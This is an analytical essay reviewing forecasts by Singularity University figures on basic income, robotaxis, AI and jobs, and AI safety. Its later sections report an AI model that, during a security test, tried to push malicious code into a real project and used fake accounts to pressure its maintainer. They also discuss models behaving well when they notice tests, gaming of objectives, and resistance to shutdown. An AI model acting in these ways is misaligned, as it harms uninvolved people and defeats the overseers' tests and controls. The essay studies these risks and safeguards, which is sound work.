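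| Who receives $11,770 a year | People | Cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unemployed | 8.3 million | $98 billion | 0.5% |
| The unemployed, plus the 55% of workers in Howard's information-processing jobs | 90 million | $1.1 trillion | 5.8% |
| Everyone aged 16 or over without a job, including students and pensioners | 102 million | $1.2 trillion | 6.6% |
| Every adult | 248 million | $2.9 trillion | 16% |

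Jacobstein compared the cost with the increase in wealth rather than total wealth. After inflation, America's annual output grew by about 24% from 2015 to 2024, or roughly $4.4 trillion in 2015 dollars. Paying the unemployed would have taken about 2% of that increase, paying everyone in Howard's scenario about a quarter, and paying every adult about two-thirds.

The claim is roughly right when few people are out of work, but wrong if automation puts as many people out of work as Howard feared. Even then the cost is not impossible, since Social Security pensions and disability benefits already cost almost 5% of GDP in 2015. But taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied about four-fifths of federal revenue, and much of that would disappear if wages did. The payment is also small, at little more than a quarter of what a typical full-time worker earned.

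In the interview, Jacobstein expected progressive countries to adopt basic income on a large scale within 5 to 10 years, between 2020 and 2025, but they did not. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected the idea. Finland ran a trial in 2017 and 2018 that paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, then let it end. The Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen in late 2025, but only about $200 a quarter, which is too little to live on.

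Finland's trial is relevant to one obstacle Jacobstein described, the belief that payments reward laziness. In the year the researchers measured, recipients worked an average of six days more than a comparison group. Finland changed its rules for other unemployed people during that year, so the payment may not explain the difference, but there was no sign that recipients stopped looking for work.

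### Cars on the computer industry's curve

Templeton gave hundreds of talks for the school, by his own count in *Videos of Brad Templeton's Talks*, and self-driving cars were his best-known subject. Singularity University's undated list of his sessions includes a talk on how computers were upending car-making and other industries that depend on transport. It could lead into a workshop set in a town where self-driving cars are arriving. Participants played technology firms, carmakers, police, unions, taxi companies, homeless people and disabled people, and argued their positions at a town hall meeting. Cascio had complained in 2010 that the school taught policy as a matter of avoiding regulation, but in this workshop executives also argued for people who might want regulation.

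The core of Templeton's argument appears in live notes of his public keynote at the NEXT14 conference in May 2014. He said that once the computer becomes the most important part of a car, cars will follow Moore's law. Most of his other predictions followed from cars being able to drive themselves around empty. People would summon a vehicle to suit each trip instead of buying one for their most demanding journey. Since most trips are made alone, most vehicles could be small and light. Electric cars would become practical because people would not have to deal with the inconvenience of charging, and cities would need far less parking.

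The weak point is using an exponential curve to predict progress in self-driving cars. Sensors and processors get cheaper in line with Moore's law, but a self-driving car also has to handle rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van. Engineers learn about these events by driving many miles, and no one has shown that safety doubles every two years.

Templeton's predicted dates for self-driving cars varied. In May 2014 he expected them on the road within 10 years. By August 2016, according to RNZ's *Are you ready for self-driving cars?* (2016), he thought self-driving cars, taxis, buses and trucks were "only a matter of a few years" away. That year he also told NZ Herald that carmakers had a decade to adapt or die. His own site, *Where Robot Cars (Robocars) Can Really Take Us*, gives a later and more cautious estimate of commercial deployment in the 2020s.

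The 2014 forecast came true. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by May 2024 it was selling about 50,000 rides a week in three cities. The 2016 forecast was too optimistic, especially about trucks, which didn't begin regular driverless deliveries on American highways until 2025. The carmakers' decade is ending, and most of them still sell cars that people own and drive.

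Jacobstein was more guarded, calling autonomous vehicles an imperfect path to saving lives in a 2019 article. He argued that they would eventually save millions, so it was important to speed up research, engineering and testing. He had good reason to call the path imperfect, since an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona the year before. Templeton was blunter, writing on his site that each year of delay meant another 33,000 deaths in the United States. That figure is right only if the cars are much safer than human drivers, which nobody could yet demonstrate in 2019.

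### Robotaxis in 2026

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

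The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The full study, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from state police records. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

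Waymo's own figures are similar. In September, it reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. It also claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the estimated number of crashes prevented, counting one injured person per crash.

Templeton and Jacobstein were talking about deaths, which are harder to measure. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had roughly three over the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human at the wheel, too few to show a difference directly. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths very likely, but the number of lives saved so far must be tiny, because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, about 12,000 times that distance.

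The service is growing quickly. It reached 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state regulator data, that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California that month, 50% more than a year before. At that rate, rides double every 21 months, within the 18 to 24 months that the school quotes for price performance. The match is probably a coincidence, because rides depend on permits, fleet size and demand, and September was only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April.

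From July to September, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total mileage rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%. Cars that circle empty between fares take up road space instead of parking spaces, although Templeton writes on his site that he expects robocars to solve most problems with parking and congestion. Waymo also still relies on remote staff, who helped cars about 4 times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile did not improve from one quarter to the next.

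When Templeton was asked in 2014 whether deliveries would be disrupted quickly, he said yes, but added that most projects aimed to save and improve lives, not to replace jobs. Drivers can still lose income even if that isn't the aim. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause. If it was, unemployment figures wouldn't show most of the lost income, and a basic income reserved for people with no job wouldn't replace most of it, because these drivers still have work.

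### Jobs since 2015

For about a decade, Jacobstein's hopeful colleagues were right. American employment rose from 149 million in 2015 to about 161 million in 2024. Unemployment was 3.7% in 2019, the lowest rate in 50 years. Howard had expected computers to be off his chart by that year. Software that could label images and transcribe speech did not replace large numbers of office workers.

Evidence since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has been less favorable to the optimists. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford had co-written *The Second Machine Age*, whose conclusions MIT IDE compared with Howard's. In 2025 he, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. After controlling for changes that affected each employer as a whole, they found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations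 where AI can do the most work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than augment it.

A relative fall of 13% would appear if employment fell by 9% in exposed occupations and rose by 5% elsewhere, so it does not mean that 13% of the jobs disappeared.

A weak economy hurts young applicants first in every kind of job, so looking only at occupations exposed to AI could easily make an ordinary slowdown look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared exposed jobs with others, which controls for a general slowdown but not for a slump confined to exposed jobs, such as the cutbacks at software companies after interest rates rose in 2022.

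The study is good evidence that AI has already reduced employment for some people, because it compares workers of different ages in the same occupations and accounts for problems at particular employers. But it does not support Jacobstein's forecast that jobs across the economy would be lost faster than they were created. He and Howard were concerned mainly with machines taking over existing jobs, but the people most affected so far seem to be those trying to get a first job, where they would have learned the trade. Jacobstein did not include training in his list of what a job provides, and a basic income would not replace it.

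## What students were told about the dangers of AI

Besides unemployment, Jacobstein worried that advanced AI could go badly wrong. He thought that nobody could now stop its development, but that careful engineering gave people "a reasonable shot" at managing the risk. He made this case to outside audiences in a 2014 talk, his 2015 essay, and a late 2016 interview with New Atlas, a technology news site. The interview took place at the school's New Zealand summit, which the reporter attended as the school's guest.

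By the end of the interview, he had changed "reasonable shot" to "a very good shot". He reasoned that far more people want to build up civilisation than tear it down, so they can put more talent and computing power into protecting it. He also thought that people had grown used to existing dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and that AI could reduce some of them, so delaying it would have a downside too.

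### The four aims from Puerto Rico

Jacobstein took his engineering programme from a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), it kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly. The institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists Jacobstein among the participants, along with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had just published *Superintelligence*.

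Both men signed the open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity. The total now exceeds 11,000.

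*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the research that the letter recommended. It gave four aims for making AI robust, which Jacobstein repeated in his essay as verification, validation, security and control. He said they applied to medical systems, among others. All four would apply, for example, to a hospital program that sets insulin doses.

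Verification means proving that a program meets a formal requirement. The hospital might require the program never to give insulin when a patient's blood sugar is below a certain level. In Russell and colleagues' formulation, the proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here φ includes the assumption that the blood-sugar sensor works. If the sensor reads too high, the proof is still correct, but the program may give insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is already too low.

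Validation means checking that the requirement was the right one. Suppose the hospital tells the program to keep as many blood-sugar readings as possible in the healthy range, and lets it decide when to take them. The program could improve its score by ordering extra tests at times when good readings are likely, without making any patient healthier. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, when it should have been told to keep the floor clean, so it dumps out its dirt and collects it again.

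Security means preventing tampering, whether by an outsider who falsifies the readings or an employee who changes the dose limits. Control means being able to recover when everything else has failed. A nurse can stop the pump, a separate device cuts off the insulin at a maximum dose, and the staff can go back to setting doses by hand.

Jacobstein's summary is close to what Russell and colleagues wrote about near-term systems. They were less confident when they applied the same four aims to much more capable AI. A system that picks the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. Proofs about systems that rewrite themselves run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Jacobstein's essay and interview mention neither problem. The letter's signers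 agreed on what to study but could still disagree about whether the research would work.

### Layers, antivirus software and good examples

In his 2014 talk, Jacobstein recommended testing advanced systems in isolation and surrounding them with layers of safeguards. By 2016 he was suggesting "perhaps a dozen" redundant control systems. How much protection these add depends on whether they fail independently. If each of 12 layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all 12 fail together once in a trillion times. But if a single cause defeats every layer once in a thousand times, they all fail together at least that often, however many layers there are. In the hospital, a power cut or a shared faulty sensor could be such a cause. A system capable enough to work out how its safeguards operate could be another.

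Jacobstein's main evidence that people could manage the risk was antivirus software. He told New Atlas that viruses and worms were "snippets of AI", that defenders also used AI to detect them, and that each side kept improving in response to the other, like predators and prey. Most viruses are simple programs that follow fixed instructions, so "AI" overstates what they do. The comparison describes security more accurately, because defenders often fail at first and then recover. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts before a researcher found a way to halt it. Jacobstein's argument holds only if people can recover from AI failures in the same way.

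Jacobstein did not think anyone could make AI moral with a simple set of rules. He expected AI systems to pick up habits and morals by observing people, as children do from their parents, so he wanted people to set a good example. Russell and colleagues discuss a related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from what they do. Human failings are a problem for both approaches. A system that watched doctors skip handwashing when they were busy might conclude that clean hands don't matter much. Jacobstein recognised the difficulty, and said that people could not expect highly ethical behaviour from AI if they did not behave ethically themselves.

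### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil said in the 2017 IEEE Spectrum survey, "Every technology since fire has had intertwined promise and peril." He said the best way to keep AI safe was "to essentially merge with it". He thought people had already begun merging with AI by relying on it for work and education, and that the machines would eventually go inside their bodies and brains.

In the same survey, the engineer Carver Mead made the historical argument. He said that people had often predicted a technology would end society, and that over the past century the good had outweighed the bad by a large margin. That record is encouraging, but people can only consult it in a world where no technology has ended civilisation. The tools in that record also could not pursue a task on their own. Merging with machines addresses the fear that people will fall behind them in ability. It does much less about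 a machine that acts alone, since a doctor with a brain implant still needs the insulin program to work properly.

### Bostrom's view

Forbes published High's interview with Jacobstein on 13 June 2016 and an interview with Bostrom two weeks later. In *Nick Bostrom On The Single Most Important Challenge*, High (2016) introduced Bostrom as perhaps the most influential thinker on AI safety and quoted him as calling AI "the single most important and daunting challenge that humanity has ever faced". High also recounted a comparison from *Superintelligence*, that the fate of people could come to depend on superintelligent machines just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. People have one advantage over gorillas because they build the machines, but Bostrom worried that they were not making full use of it.

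Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times profile published the following month, reported that Bostrom saw AI as both the world's greatest opportunity and its greatest threat. Kurzweil could have agreed. Bostrom differed from the school's teachers over whether familiar kinds of safeguard would keep working. He told IEEE Spectrum that his concern was "scalable control", which meant engineering AI so that it continues to behave as intended however intelligent it becomes. The antivirus comparison is little help here, because virus writers and antivirus engineers are both human and neither side has ever been far more intelligent than the other.

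### Whether the danger needs a malicious person

Jacobstein placed much of his confidence in most people being on the side of civilisation, which matters a great deal if the main danger is bad people with powerful tools. He also saw a risk in OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, because its plans would spread powerful AI around the world, though he expected it to do more good than harm.

Bostrom thought the danger could arise without any malice. The Reason interview *How To Thwart A Robot Apocalypse* describes his worry that designers might fail to set a machine's goals properly. In an interview for a 2018 book published by Packt, he said that a machine whose objective differed from what people really want would produce "a future shaped in accordance with alien criteria". The insulin program that tests patients at convenient times is a harmless version of this. If it were much more capable and controlled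 more of the hospital, it might also treat a nurse who overrides it as an obstacle to a good score.

Jacobstein told New Atlas that he wanted backup controls because something could go wrong "with the best of intentions". Safeguards such as a cut-off on the pump work the same way whether a criminal or a badly chosen goal causes the problem.

An incident in July 2026 gave both men some support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test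 in 9 of 43 runs, and some of these actions affected real people and organisations.

Nobody had asked for the attack. Anthropic had also reviewed separate incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and identified "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Bostrom was therefore right about malice. But AISI says the attack during its own test caused no real-world harm, and it responded by improving its isolation, monitoring and security. It now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is Jacobstein's argument for layers.

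The AISI incident also supports his 2014 advice on isolation. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A properly isolated model could not have reached the maintainer. Even a specialist safety institute chose not to isolate the model, which shows how hard the advice is to follow, since testers learn less about how a model behaves on the real internet when they isolate it.

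### What there is to verify

Jacobstein told New Atlas that verification checks whether software "meets a formal spec". This check suited the expert systems he had worked with at Teknowledge, because engineers could read the systems' rules. A neural network has a vast number of numerical settings instead of readable rules. Engineers can verify that the training software works as designed and still not know how the network will handle an unusual patient.

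Russell and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the mathematical guarantees for learning systems mostly covered unrealistically simple settings, and even there required impractically large amounts of data. Nobody can verify the specification itself either, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with. Their hardest example was turning a whole body of law into a formal goal. This was far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would work badly anyway, because people have to apply laws with judgement.

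Jacobstein could answer that engineers don't need to verify the network if they verify what surrounds it. The cut-off on an insulin pump is a few lines of ordinary code, and a proof about that code holds whatever the network recommends. Russell and colleagues also proposed building AI on verified components, and pointed to seL4, an operating system core that engineers had mathematically checked against its specification.

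Jacobstein's engineering suited the narrow AI of 2016 better than the systems it was meant to prepare for. It works well for the pump, where designers can list most of the dangerous actions in advance. It works much less well for a general-purpose model that can write software, send messages and open accounts, because each of those actions is usually harmless, and whether it does harm depends on its purpose and whom it affects.

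### Tests and real use

Even without a specification, a hospital could test the program many times. If it makes no serious errors in 3,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of serious errors below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a million doses a day, that still allows up to 1,000 serious errors a day. The rule applies only if the program behaves the same way on the ward as it does in tests.

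Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that this assumption could fail. A capable system with the wrong goals might behave well during testing so that it would be released. This worry has little practical importance for a program that can't tell a test from real use. Today's leading models often seem able to tell the difference, and sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested.

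The July incident involved the opposite mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report, describes simulated versions of the original test. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The report gives similar results for models from other companies, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

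The second finding is also a problem for Jacobstein's comparison with children. The model had learned enough from people to recognise the harm, but that often didn't stop it.

Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either better training had improved the models, or the models had recognised that they were being evaluated. A hospital deciding whether to install one would need to know which, since only the improvement from training would carry over to the ward.

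Jacobstein's side can point out that testing did reveal the problem, and that some tests have had reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That result is useful, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, since a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

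### Liability and law

Jacobstein did not trust companies to regulate themselves. He told New Atlas that AI systems have no legal standing, so the people who own or deploy them must answer for what the systems do, as a company answers for its employees. This would work reasonably well for the insulin program, because an injured patient could sue, which gives the hospital and its supplier a financial reason to be careful. Liability is a weaker deterrent for the disasters Bostrom had in mind, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to sue.

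Jacobstein was more doubtful about new regulation, which was not his "first or second choice". He thought it would be slow, and that lawyers who knew little about the technology would write it. He was right about the pace. California's SB 53, one of the first American laws aimed at the most advanced AI, took effect in January 2026, more than nine years after the interview. But technologists helped shape it. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, the governor sought advice from a group whose three leaders included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes.

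SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. These rules are close to the "accountability and transparency" that Jacobstein wanted, and they leave engineering decisions to the companies. He also thought liability for outcomes should keep owners careful, but the law's fines add little to that liability. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

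The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the Puerto Rico meeting, now opposes his claim that stopping was impossible. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed, about 12 times as many as signed the 2015 letter, but no country has adopted such a ban.
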